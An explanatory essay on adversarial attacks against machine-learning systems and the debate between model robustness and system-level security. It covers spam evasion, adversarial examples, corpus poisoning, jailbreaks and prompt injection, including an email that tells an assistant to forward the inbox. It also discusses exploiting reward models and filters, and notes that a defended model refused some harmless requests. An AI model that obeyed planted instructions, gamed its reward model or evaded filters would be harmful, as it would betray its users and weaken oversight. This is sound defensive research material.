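# Adversarial attacks on deployed AI systems and the case for robustness research

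## Adversarial attacks and the systems they target

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a machine-learning system fail by choosing some of the data it learns from or acts on. For example, a spammer might pad a message with innocent words until a filter lets it through, or someone might alter the pixels of a photograph until a classifier mislabels it. An attacker might also hide an instruction in a web page that an AI assistant will later read. Adversarial machine learning is the study of these attacks and defences against them.

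Such attacks differ from ordinary hacking because they exploit a system's statistics. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), limit the field to attacks on "the statistical, data-based nature of ML systems". A bug in a spam filter's code that lets an outsider run programs on the mail server is an ordinary security hole, which a programmer can patch. An attack on the filter's statistics requires no bug. The attacker chooses the words in a message, and the filter adds up evidence from them as its designers intended.

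### Where an attack enters

A machine-learning model is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters or weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Once deployed, the model takes an input and returns a label, a score or, for a language model, text. An attacker can interfere during training or after deployment.

An attacker's earliest opportunity is data poisoning, which means planting material in the training data to change the model's later behaviour. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled just 1% of the messages used to train SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter, could make the filter useless. They also built a narrower attack that kept a victim from receiving particular emails. An attacker with the same access can also create a backdoor, which is harder to detect because the behaviour stays hidden until a chosen trigger, such as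 a phrase or a small mark on an image, appears in the input.

Most research has studied attacks through the inputs to a model already in use. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered or created to make the model give a wrong or unwanted output. The attack doesn't change the model's parameters.

The newest way to attack AI systems exists because many of them now look up information before they answer. If a language model reads documents from a company wiki or the open web, anyone who can write to that collection can put text in front of the model. Planting or editing documents for this purpose is called corpus poisoning. Unlike data poisoning, it changes what the model reads when answering, not how the model was trained. The attack can therefore work even when the user's question is honest and nobody has tampered with the model.

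### Threat models

Calling a system "robust" means little without a threat model, which specifies an attacker's goals, knowledge and resources, and what the attacker can change. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) gives an early worked-out example, in which the targets are detectors of malicious PDF files.

Biggio and colleagues consider an attacker who wants a malicious file to pass as legitimate. The detector computes a score for each file and flags the file if the score is zero or above. A score just below zero would evade detection, but a defender could catch that file by lowering the threshold slightly, so they assume the attacker pushes the score as low as possible. The attacker can't change the training data and can modify a file only up to a maximum distance from the original. With PDFs, the attacker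 can only add content, because removing it isn't feasible.

They then vary what the attacker knows. With perfect knowledge, she has the trained model. With limited knowledge, she knows how the detector represents files and what type of classifier it uses, but has neither the trained model nor its training data. She collects similar files of her own and trains a stand-in on them, ideally with labels she gets by querying the real detector. She then attacks the stand-in and hopes the same attack works on the real detector.

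Researchers now call an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the model's parameters, and black-box if she sees only its outputs. An attacker who uses a stand-in model falls somewhere between the two. The attacker's resources also matter. For a black-box attacker, the limit is often the number of queries she can send before someone notices or the bill gets too large. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it must beat.

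One common measurement is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of targets, on which an attack reaches its stated goal. Another is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still gets right when an attacker may alter each one within a stated limit. For images, the usual limit lets each pixel value change by at most 8/255 of its full range, which people barely notice. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, describe resistance within such a limit as necessary for robustness but not sufficient. A model that withstands these changes may still fail when somebody puts a sticker on the object.

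### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In this case the user is the attacker, and the developer or the public is harmed.

In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in text that a model reads, to make the model act against its user's wishes. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise the morning's email, and one message might contain text telling the assistant to forward the inbox elsewhere. The danger is greater when the model is an agent, meaning that it can call tools such as search, email or code execution to carry out a task.

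The two attacks need different remedies. In the email case, the problem is that somebody with no right to instruct the model told it to forward an email. Training the model to refuse harmful requests doesn't address this, because forwarding an email is harmless and the user might well request it tomorrow.

Terminology in the literature is inconsistent. The NIST taxonomy uses "prompt injection" broadly and reserves "indirect prompt injection" for the planted kind. Its index still reflects the same distinction, listing misuse of a model under prompt injection but not under indirect prompt injection, which it classes as a threat to availability, integrity and privacy.

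Neither attack has a natural limit like 8/255. An image attack needs one because an attacker who could change the image freely could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, and the classifier would be right to label it a dog. A harmful answer is unwanted whatever prompt produced it, so researchers almost always let the attacker write any prompt, as Rando and colleagues point out.

### From spam filters to image classifiers

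Research on adversarial attacks began before 2014 and the rise of deep learning, as the early work on spam shows. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey of twenty years of work, Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) call the belief that the field began then a widespread misconception.

At the 2004 MIT Spam Conference, the programmer John Graham-Cumming described how to find the words that would get a spam message past a particular filter. Most filters then were "naive Bayesian", meaning they learned how often each word occurred in spam and in legitimate mail ("ham"), then combined the evidence word by word. In *spam classification breaker*, a mailing-list post from February of that year, Graham-Cumming (2004) attributed the weakness to that naivety, since such a filter will "accept a hammy word no matter where it appears". He also reported that around 40% of the uncommon words found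 near his own email address on the web were pure ham, and a spammer could collect these words while harvesting the address.

Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, tried a cruder attack that required no knowledge of the target filter. They added random words to one short spam message, making 1,000 variants for each number of words added. SpamBayes, trained on 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages, caught the original. With 100 common English words added, it classified 943 of the 1,000 variants as legitimate and the rest as unsure; with 200, it classified them all as legitimate. Random dictionary words worked less well, and even 400 of them got only 858 variants through. Adding the original message to the training data helped the filter only slightly. A second filter, CRM114, let nothing through in any of these tests. The experiment was small, as Wittel and Wu acknowledged,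 with only one message and two filters, but its central result became familiar in later work: an easy attack can defeat one system and fail against a similar one.

Those early attacks worked on simple filters. Biggio and colleagues extended evasion to more complicated, non-linear classifiers by treating it as an optimisation problem. If a classifier's score is smooth enough, an attacker can compute its gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes with each feature of the input. The attacker moves the input a short way in the direction that lowers the score, brings it back within the permitted distance if it has gone too far, and repeats. Biggio and colleagues also added a term that pulls the input towards known legitimate files, because a classifier's scores are unreliable in regions where it has seen little data. According to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a review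 of PDF attacks, fewer than ten added keywords were enough to evade a linear detector, and the same work gave the first evidence that non-linear malware detectors were also vulnerable.

Adversarial attacks became famous through work on image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network assign it a chosen wrong label. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. In one set of pictures, AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled every altered image an ostrich.

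More surprisingly, the examples carried over from one network to another. Szegedy and colleagues built adversarial examples against a small network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A second network with layers of a different size misclassified 20.3% of them, but it made no errors on images altered with random noise of a larger average size. So the adversarial examples weren't exploiting a quirk of one training run. This matters for security because an attacker can build examples against a stand-in model and use them against the real target.

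### How small changes add up

A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed an explanation that fits in a few lines of arithmetic.

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three colour values per pixel, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers, which we can scale to run from 0 to 1. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, plus a constant, to get a score. A positive score means "cat" and a negative score means "dog". Suppose every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05, and the image scores +3, well inside the "cat" range.

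Now an attacker who knows the weights moves every value by 8/255, or about 0.031, against the sign of its weight: down where the weight is positive, up where it is negative. Each move lowers the score by only 0.05 × 0.031, or about 0.0016. But every one of them pushes the same way, and there are 3,072 of them:

3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255 ≈ 4.8

The score drops from +3 to −1.8, and the classifier answers "dog". (Values already close to 0 or 1 can't move the full distance, which would trim the shift a little in practice.)

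Random noise of the same size has much less effect. If each value moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the changes mostly cancel, and the score typically shifts by about 0.09. The attacker's shift is 55 times as large (the square root of 3,072), only because the attacker chooses the direction of each change. That shift equals the step size times the average size of a weight times the number of inputs. With the same limit on each pixel, a larger image therefore lets an attacker combine more small changes.

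Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are nearly linear because designers favour nearly linear components, which are easy to train. This suggested a quick attack, the fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient of the network's error with respect to each pixel, then moves every pixel by a fixed step in the direction that increases the error. People can still read handwritten digits after a step of 0.25, but one type of deep network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

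The linear account explains why adversarial examples don't require deep networks. A linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error under the same attack. The account also offers a reason why examples that fool one network often fool another. If networks trained on the same task learn roughly similar weights, changing an input in a direction that raises one network's error will tend to raise another's.

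Goodfellow and colleagues conceded that the linear theory doesn't explain some mistakes, including some that carry over between models. Many modern networks divide the space of possible inputs into regions and are exactly linear within each one. On a strict reading of the theory, an image and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie in different regions, with more non-linearity along the attack's direction than along a random one. The paper treats this as falsifying the theory's basic assumption. That seems right for the strict reading, but the result is less decisive against a looser one, since a network's output can stay nearly linear along a path that crosses many regions.

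Deep networks, unlike linear models, can represent functions that resist small changes, as Goodfellow and colleagues stressed. The arithmetic does not explain why ordinary training so reliably produces functions that don't. Theorists are still working on this, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) refers to the existing explanations only as "some attempts".

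### A system that retrieves before it answers

The systems in these experiments take one input from one source. Many current language-model products use several sources, most often through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system finds documents relevant to a question and supplies them to a language model, which then answers. A company might use RAG to answer customers' questions from its manuals and past support tickets, without retraining a model every time a manual changes.

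A RAG system has two main parts. The retriever picks documents for a query, and the generator, a language model, writes an answer from them.

| Step | What happens | Whose text enters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indexing (in advance) | The system cuts its documents into passages and computes a vector, a list of numbers, for each | That of anyone who can write to the collection: staff, suppliers, customers, strangers on the web |
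| Query | Someone asks a question | The user's |
| Vector | An encoder turns the question into a vector of the same kind | None |
| Ranking | The retriever scores the passages against the question and keeps the top few | None new, but this step settles whose passages go forward |
| Prompt | The application joins its instructions, the chosen passages and the question | The developer's, alongside the user's and that of the passages' authors |
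| Answer | The generator continues from the prompt | The model's own |

A dense retriever compares texts by comparing their vectors. An encoder produces these vectors and has learned to place texts with related meanings close together. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the question "How long do I have to return a kettle?" becomes (0.9, 0.2), a passage on refunds becomes (0.8, 0.3), and a passage on holiday opening hours becomes (0.1, 0.9). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78 for refunds and 0.09 + 0.18 = 0.27 for opening hours, so the retriever ranks the refund passage higher.

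This is the same kind of weighted sum as in the image example, with the question's vector as the weights. The sum doesn't measure whether a passage is true or who wrote it. An attacker can't set a passage's numbers directly, but she can choose its words to influence its ranking.

At the prompt step, the system combines text from people with very different levels of authority into one sequence. The developer's instructions may label the retrieved passages as reference material, and the model may have learned to respect those labels. But nothing in the way a language model ordinarily reads its input enforces that boundary the way an operating system stops one user from overwriting another's files. If the generator is also an agent, then when it calls a tool, the text the tool returns is added to the prompt for the next step.

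An attack on a RAG system has to succeed at two steps, compared with one for an image classifier. The planted passage must rank high enough to be retrieved for the targeted questions, and it must then change what the generator writes.

### Three views of what to do

People who accept all of this still disagree about what follows from it. One view is that models themselves must become robust, through either adversarial training (training a model on attacks generated against it) or certified robustness (a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the output). A second view is that models will stay fallible for the foreseeable future, so the surrounding system must provide security by restricting what the model can read and do. Tekeste and colleagues make a similar distinction, treating robustness as a property of a model and safety as a property of a system, which can be safe even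 if the model inside it remains vulnerable. A third view is that much robustness research addresses the wrong problem or lacks a way to measure progress. Rando and colleagues, who hold a version of this view, warn that another decade of such work may produce little of value.

They disagree about facts as well as strategy, including whether real attackers use these techniques or have easier ways in, and whether any defence survives an attacker who knows how it works. If models become harder to fool simply by becoming more capable, dedicated robustness research is somewhat less urgent. Otherwise, the restrictions around them have to last. For systems that retrieve documents, it also matters whether a defender can stop a planted passage before the generator reads it. All of these disputes involve a more basic disagreement about what a test would have to show before anyone should trust a deployed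 system.

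## The case for making models themselves robust

In a deployed AI system, the model interprets untrusted input. A mail server can check who sent a message, but it can't tell whether a paragraph in that message is a question, a quotation or an order, so the model has to. If an attacker controls how the model interprets the message, the rest of the system will act on the wrong interpretation, even though every other component is working as designed.

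Making the model itself robust matters more when many products share it. Most companies that sell a language-model product build on a model that somebody else trained. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a research agenda for the field, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) pointed out that a single compromised upstream model could spread backdoors to everything built on it. Weaknesses that nobody planted can spread the same way, so an attack that works on the shared model is worth trying on every product that uses it. The companies selling those products usually can't retrain the model to fix it, but a repair to the shared model can reach all of them at once.

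Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that safety is hard to add late. They cite a report for the US Department of Defense which found that engineers make about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety early in development. They also point to the internet, which was designed without safety or security in mind and is still insecure after decades of patches. The 75% figure comes from general safety engineering, so it is only suggestive here. But neural networks do seem harder to fix after they are built than ordinary software. A programmer can often fix a bug by changing a few lines, while a network's behaviour is spread over millions of weights, with no separate modules where an error can be found and contained. If so, robustness has to come mostly from training, and researchers have to work out how to train for it before it is urgently needed.

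### Filters, monitors and reward models can be fooled too

A filter placed in front of a vulnerable model, or a monitor placed behind it, must itself be robust to protect the model. A filter for harmful text has to do the same job as the model, reading untrusted text and deciding what it means, so developers usually build it by training another model. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of neural networks that detect intruders or malware, where the system fails if an attacker can fool the detector.

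Adam Gleave's group at FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, develops this worry in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). The essay distinguishes the main system, which acts in the world, from "helpers", the learned models that developers use to train or check it. Gleave's group worries more about the helpers, because a flawed helper can give the main system the wrong aims, while a main system with good aims and a few exploitable flaws might not be dangerous.

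One common helper is a reward model. Developers train it on people's judgements of answers, then train a language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This second stage searches at length for high-scoring answers, and some answers can score highly by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. The reward model therefore faces something like an adversarial attack even if nobody intends one. Gleave's group notes that reward models give high scores to some kinds of gibberish, and that developers add a penalty to stop the language model from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. The penalty limits how much training can exploit the reward model's mistakes, but it doesn't fix them. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise compare errors in a learned reward function to adversarial examples, and conclude that such functions must be adversarially robust.

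The risk depends on how a helper is used. Gleave's group rates it as high for reward models, because training directly rewards the main system for fooling them, and low to medium for tools that only audit a model, because nothing trains the model to fool the auditor. If developers use the audit to decide whether to restart training, however, they reintroduce some of that pressure. The group acknowledges that these ratings are subjective, but the same reasoning applies to filters in products. An attacker who can see a filter's verdict and retry a thousand times is in much the same position as a training process, and a far stronger one than an attacker with a single attempt.

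Using several filters helps less than one might hope. Szegedy and colleagues found that examples that fool one network often fool another. An attacker can also combine tricks aimed at each filter. Checks that work in very different ways are harder to beat together.

This argument applies only to learned safety components, which inherit the weakness they are supposed to cover. Some safety components don't have to be learned. For example, a rule that an assistant may email only people in the user's address book doesn't involve interpreting anything. Gleave's group prefers methods that tolerate vulnerable models over more work on robustness, a field it describes as crowded and slow-moving. It compares robustness research to fixing security holes in programs, and its preferred approach to limiting what each program is allowed to do. But it concedes that even with tight limits, "we still need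 some core, trusted component". I think the most defensible case for robustness is that some model, perhaps a small one with a narrow job, has to withstand attack.

It is uncertain whether AI systems can be made robust. In 2023 Gleave's group estimated a 20% chance that researchers solve robustness before AI transforms the world, a 45% chance that they solve it afterward, and a 35% chance that they never do. The group set a low bar, counting the problem as solved if nobody can practically exploit these systems to cause a catastrophe. The history of cryptography gives some reason for hope. Codebreakers defeated new ciphers for centuries, and even the Data Encryption Standard of 1975 was broken in 1999, largely because its keys were short. Its successor, adopted in 2001, has withstood heavy scrutiny ever since. Robustness research could have similar success if somebody finds the right method.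 But nobody has defined an unwanted answer from a language model as exactly as cryptographers define a broken cipher.

### Adversarial training

The main way to make a model robust is adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its standard form. Ordinary training looks for parameters, written θ, that make the model's average loss small. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how wrong the model is on an input x whose correct label is y. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside that average:

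min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the attacker's change to the input, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as all changes of at most 8/255 to each pixel value. In the inner part of the formula, the attacker picks the permitted change to each training image that most increases the model's loss. In the outer part, the trainer picks the parameters that perform best against those changes.

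Earlier defences mostly targeted particular attacks. This defence starts from the guarantee that if the worst-case loss on an image is small enough, no permitted change to that image can fool the model, whatever method the attacker uses.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues in small steps. Suppose a pixel has a value of 120 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change it to anything between 112 and 128. PGD starts at a random point in that range, say 123. As long as the gradient shows that a higher value would increase the loss, PGD adds 2 at each step, reaching 125, then 127, then 129. Because 129 is out of bounds, PGD brings the value back to 128 (this is the "projection"). All the other pixels are changing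 at the same time, which can reverse the gradient for this one, so the next step might lower it to 126. The one-step method would have moved the pixel from 120 to 128 and stopped.

In the outer update, which is simpler, the trainer takes the altered image with its original label, works out how the loss changes with each parameter, and adjusts the parameters to reduce that loss. The trainer then runs PGD against the updated model and repeats the cycle.

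The worst change to an image depends on the model's parameters, so it isn't obvious that this works. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, the trainer can ignore this dependence and still reduce the worst-case loss. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to real networks, because they aren't smooth and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on their observation that the loss fell steadily during training.

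They also checked whether PGD was missing much worse attacks. For each of several images, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They conjectured that no attacker using only gradients would do much better. This is decent evidence, but the guarantee depends on a conjecture about how well PGD searches.

Mądry and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. With ordinary training, their larger network classified 95.2% of unaltered test images correctly. Adversarial training lowered that to 87.3%, but the network still got 45.8% right under a 20-step PGD attack. They called this significant but "still far from satisfactory".

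Two of their other findings explain much of what came later. The first is that robustness depends on the strength of the attack used in training. When they trained the network on large changes from the one-step method, it learned to handle that attack but had no resistance to PGD. The second is that robustness depends on the size of the network. Under PGD training, a small network assigned every image to the same class, even though ordinary training could make it accurate. A robust classifier needs a more complicated boundary than one that only separates the original images, because it has to keep a whole box of altered images on the correct side.

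### Progress on one benchmark

The public leaderboard RobustBench tracks the progress of this approach by testing each entry with AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks. In April 2026 the top entry for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was still a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

| Entry | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
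| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training, no defence | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| A small network with provable robustness (2020) | 44.73% | 32.24% (proved) |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Robust accuracy rose by about 30 points in seven years, on a dataset that researchers regard as a toy problem. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the leading entry on RobustBench correctly classifies 75.22% of unaltered images and 42.66% under attack.

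Would more computing power close the gap? Gleave's group had asked for scaling laws, formulas that predict how robustness improves with size, because a gap that widens with scale would be bad news. Bartoldson and colleagues produced some for CIFAR-10. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images, and fitted the results to a formula:

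loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, while E is the loss that remains no matter how large they become. In the fitted version, B and E also depend on how realistic the synthetic images are.

The formula indicated that the previous record holder was too large and had been trained on too few images. Using the same amount of compute, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of its size that beat it by about one point. Their record of 73.71% came from a larger training run.

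The longer forecast is discouraging. They predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations. That is roughly a billion times what their best network needed, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. An extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude could easily be off by a factor of a hundred, but even a hundredth of that computation would be too expensive.

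Some attacks change an image so much that its label no longer fits, which helps explain why the figure is 90% and not 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 altered test images that fooled their best network. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify them, and the team judged 727 to be invalid, meaning that the picture no longer clearly showed what its label said. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the human classifiers made the same mistake as the network. The pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and at that size a change of 8/255 can sometimes make a horse look like something else.

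So part of the apparent failure comes from the test. Without the invalid images, the network scores 79.49% and people would score an estimated 96.46%, still a gap of 17 points. The human figure is a rough estimate based on three people who knew the project, and it assumes they would have correctly classified every image that the network did. The attacks also targeted the network, and an attacker who could optimise against human vision might lower the human score too.

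### What adversarial training costs

Adversarial training takes a lot of compute because every update includes an attack. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that, with the usual ten attack steps, each training iteration takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. Their best network also trained on 300 million synthetic images, whereas the original CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000.

Robust networks lose more accuracy on unaltered images than the leaderboard suggests. The best robust network is only about one point behind the leaderboard's undefended network, but that undefended network is an old design. *VanillaBench* (2026) instead uses an ordinary CIFAR-10 model with 99.44% accuracy as its reference. The best robust network makes about eleven times as many mistakes as that model on unaltered images (6.32% against 0.56%). Some of the difference comes from better architectures, but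 robust models are still substantially less accurate when *VanillaBench* compares them with ordinary models of the same or a similar design.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are and how much harm they do. If one input in a thousand is an attack and attacks always fool the ordinary model, that model gets about 660 of 100,000 inputs wrong, while the robust one gets about 6,340 wrong. If all mistakes are equally bad, the robust model is better only when more than about 7% of inputs are attacks. A photo album should clearly use the ordinary model. A malware detector could be better off with the robust one, because one successful attack may do more harm than thousands of false alarms.

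Adversarial training also protects a model only against the set of changes its trainer chose. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and its accuracy dropped sharply soon after the attack passed that limit. Real attackers don't have to respect any such limit. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of copyright detection, where someone can rotate an image to avoid detection. Malware only needs to get past the detector and doesn't have to resemble a particular harmless program.

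Adding every known attack to the training set doesn't obviously solve this. Tramèr and colleagues, cited by Gleave's group, found that making a model more robust to one type of change can make it less robust to another. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) summarises a larger test in which Dai and colleagues ran nine types of attack at 20 strengths against 16 models. When the attacker could choose the worst attack for each model, the models did worse than random guessing. Talluri also reports a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness in leading CIFAR-10 models, but that figure comes from one independent researcher's own software, so it deserves less weight.

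Supporters of robustness research can accept all this. Hendrycks and colleagues defended simplified problems as a way to make progress, but warned against focusing too much on any one of them. They wanted researchers to study attacks that visibly change the input and attacks that the defender hasn't seen. They also suggested using information that defenders often have but benchmarks leave out. For example, a self-driving car has several cameras, and an attack that works on one camera's images may be inconsistent with the images from the others.

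### Certified robustness

Adversarial training cannot rule out a worse attack that PGD missed. A certificate proves that no such attack exists within a stated limit. The certificate for the provable network in the table comes from bounding how far each internal value could move when the pixels change. For deep networks these bounds tend to become too loose to be useful, which helps explain why the table's example of this approach is a small network with 44.73% accuracy.

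Randomised smoothing works with much larger networks because it treats the network as a black box. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) sets out the version that most later work uses. To classify an image, the system makes many copies, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, and runs the network on all of them. It then returns the class that the network predicted most often. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, so a larger σ means noisier copies.

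Suppose 'cat' wins, and let p be a lower bound on the probability that the network answers "cat" on a noisy copy. The system estimates p from the votes, with a small allowance for bad luck in the sampling. Then no change to the image smaller than R can alter the result, where

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is how many standard deviations above the mean a point must be for a share p of a bell curve to lie below it. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so R is about 0.64.

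The proof is based on the worst network that could have produced those votes. When an attacker shifts the image by a small distance, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it, but the old and new clouds largely overlap. The network gives the same answers wherever they overlap, so the vote can change only by a limited amount. The worst network has a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's shift, and a shift of size d reduces its probability of "cat" from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹. In the example, a shift of 0.3 lowers the probability from 90% to about 75%, and "cat" keeps winning until the shift reaches 0.64, where the probability falls to 50%. Every other network with the same p does at least as well, so the certificate holds regardless of how the network works inside.

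R is a straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, so it is hard to compare with a limit of 8/255 on each value. If an attacker spreads a distance of 0.64 evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, each value changes by only about 3/255. To cover every attack within 8/255, R would have to be about 1.74, and with σ = 0.5 the network would have to classify 99.975% of noisy copies as "cat". Raising σ increases R for a given p, but it also makes the copies harder to recognise, which lowers p.

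Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, against changes of up to 0.5. Later methods did better, and Gleave's group cites DensePure, a leading method in 2022, which certified 77.8% of ImageNet images against changes within one limit and 54.6% within a limit three times as large. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 84%, which ordinary models had reached four years earlier. Certificates also depend on the software that produces them, and according to Talluri, a test suite called SoundnessBench revealed bugs in three established verification programs.

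These proofs are hard to extend to a chatbot. Gaussian noise can't be added directly to words, so researchers have tried deleting or replacing words at random and taking a vote among the model's outputs. That can certify a text classifier against an attacker who changes, for example, three words. But someone who writes a jailbreak or plants an instruction in a web page can write as many words as they like. Small changes can also be meaningful, since adding "not" to a request should change the answer.

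Voting is also harder to apply to a chatbot's output than to a choice among ten labels, because a chatbot can phrase the same answer in countless ways and the votes would rarely agree. The system could instead have a second model judge whether each answer is harmful and count those verdicts, but the proof would then cover the second model's verdicts, and an attacker could try to fool that model. Certificates are more promising for narrower tasks, including some ways of combining retrieved documents.

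### Training language models to resist attacks

Adversarial training is also harder with language models, because the inner attack has to search through text. PGD makes small numerical changes to pixel values, but words can't be changed by small numerical amounts. Existing methods of searching for effective strings of text are slow, and running one for every training example would take a lot of computation. Gleave's group also cites work by Ziegler and colleagues in which a language model remained exploitable after considerable adversarial training. Several well-known defences therefore skip the inner search and either train on attacks that developers write from templates or use no attacks at all.

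Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI took the first approach in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They ranked the sources of text in a prompt, with the developer's instructions at the top, then the user's, and then text from web pages and tools. They then generated training examples that teach the model to follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits with the higher-ranked ones, and to answer as though the instruction weren't there if it conflicts with them. They treated every instruction in text from web pages and tools as a conflict.

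They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo in this way and reported that its defence against attempts to extract the developer's instructions improved by 63%. Its resistance to jailbreaks improved by more than 30%, even though they had left jailbreaks out of the training data. This is some evidence that the model learned a general rule rather than just memorising attacks. The trained model also ignored or refused some harmless requests.

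StruQ, from Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), adds a clearer boundary between instructions and data. The application puts the user's instruction in one part of the prompt and the untrusted text in another, separated by special markers. Ordinary code removes those markers from the untrusted text, so an attacker can't fake the boundary. The developers then train the model on examples with instructions planted in the data part, where the correct response follows only the user's instruction. This training is necessary because the markers alone don't stop the model from following instructions in the data.

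Chen and colleagues reported that hand-written prompt injections almost never worked against StruQ, but attacks that used gradients to search for an effective string still succeeded more than half the time on one of their models. Mądry and colleagues saw a similar pattern with images, where training on a weak attack gave little protection against a stronger one.

SecAlign, by Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), keeps the separated prompt but changes the training. Each training example includes a response that follows the user's instruction and one that follows the planted instruction, and the training raises the probability of the first relative to the second. This widens the gap between their probabilities more than StruQ does, because StruQ trains the model only on the desired response. The developers reported that various prompt injections succeeded less than 10% of the time, including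 attacks much more sophisticated than those in the training data.

Circuit breakers, which Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), mainly target jailbreaks and don't need examples of attacks. Many different prompts can lead to a harmful answer, but the model's internal state while it writes that answer may look similar each time, so the method targets that state. The developers collect harmful answers and record the internal values the original model computes for them. They then train the model so that its new internal values for those answers point in an unrelated direction, which tends to make the answer break down into nonsense. The training also keeps the internal values for harmless text close to the original, so that the model stays useful.

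Zou and colleagues tested this against a range of jailbreaks. On average, it reduced compliance with harmful requests by 87% for a Mistral model and 90% for a Llama 3 model, with little loss of ability on standard tests.

The developers of the defences reported all these results themselves, and attackers who adapted to the defences later bypassed several of them. The defences also cover different threats. Circuit breakers need a collection of outputs that the model should never produce, which developers can assemble for weapons advice but not for ordinary actions such as forwarding an email.

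## The case for securing the system around the model

The instruction hierarchy, StruQ and SecAlign make attacks succeed less often, but none guarantees that an attack will fail. People who prefer to secure the surrounding system expect future model defenses to lack that guarantee too, so they limit what the model can do if an attack succeeds.

### No enforced boundary between instructions and data

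Security professionals often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an attack on websites that dates from the 1990s. A website may build a database command by pasting in something a visitor typed, such as a name. If the visitor types part of a command instead, the database may run it. Parameterised queries fix this by sending the database a command with a blank in it, separately from the visitor's text. The database then treats whatever the visitor typed only as a value for the blank.

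In a December 2025 post titled *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls comparing the two attacks dangerous. He argues that language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query. A model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. Marking untrusted text and training the model to respect the marks, as StruQ's developers did, makes attacks harder but doesn't enforce a separation between instructions and data. He sees "a good chance" that nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection the way programmers mitigated SQL injection, and he warns buyers about products that claim to stop it.

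His argument shows that a model's behaviour isn't guaranteed, but not that models must fail often. A model might learn the distinction so well that attacks rarely work. But a low failure rate is less reassuring when attackers can keep trying. If a planted instruction works 1% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends a hundred emails has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts don't improve an attacker's chances against a parameterised query.

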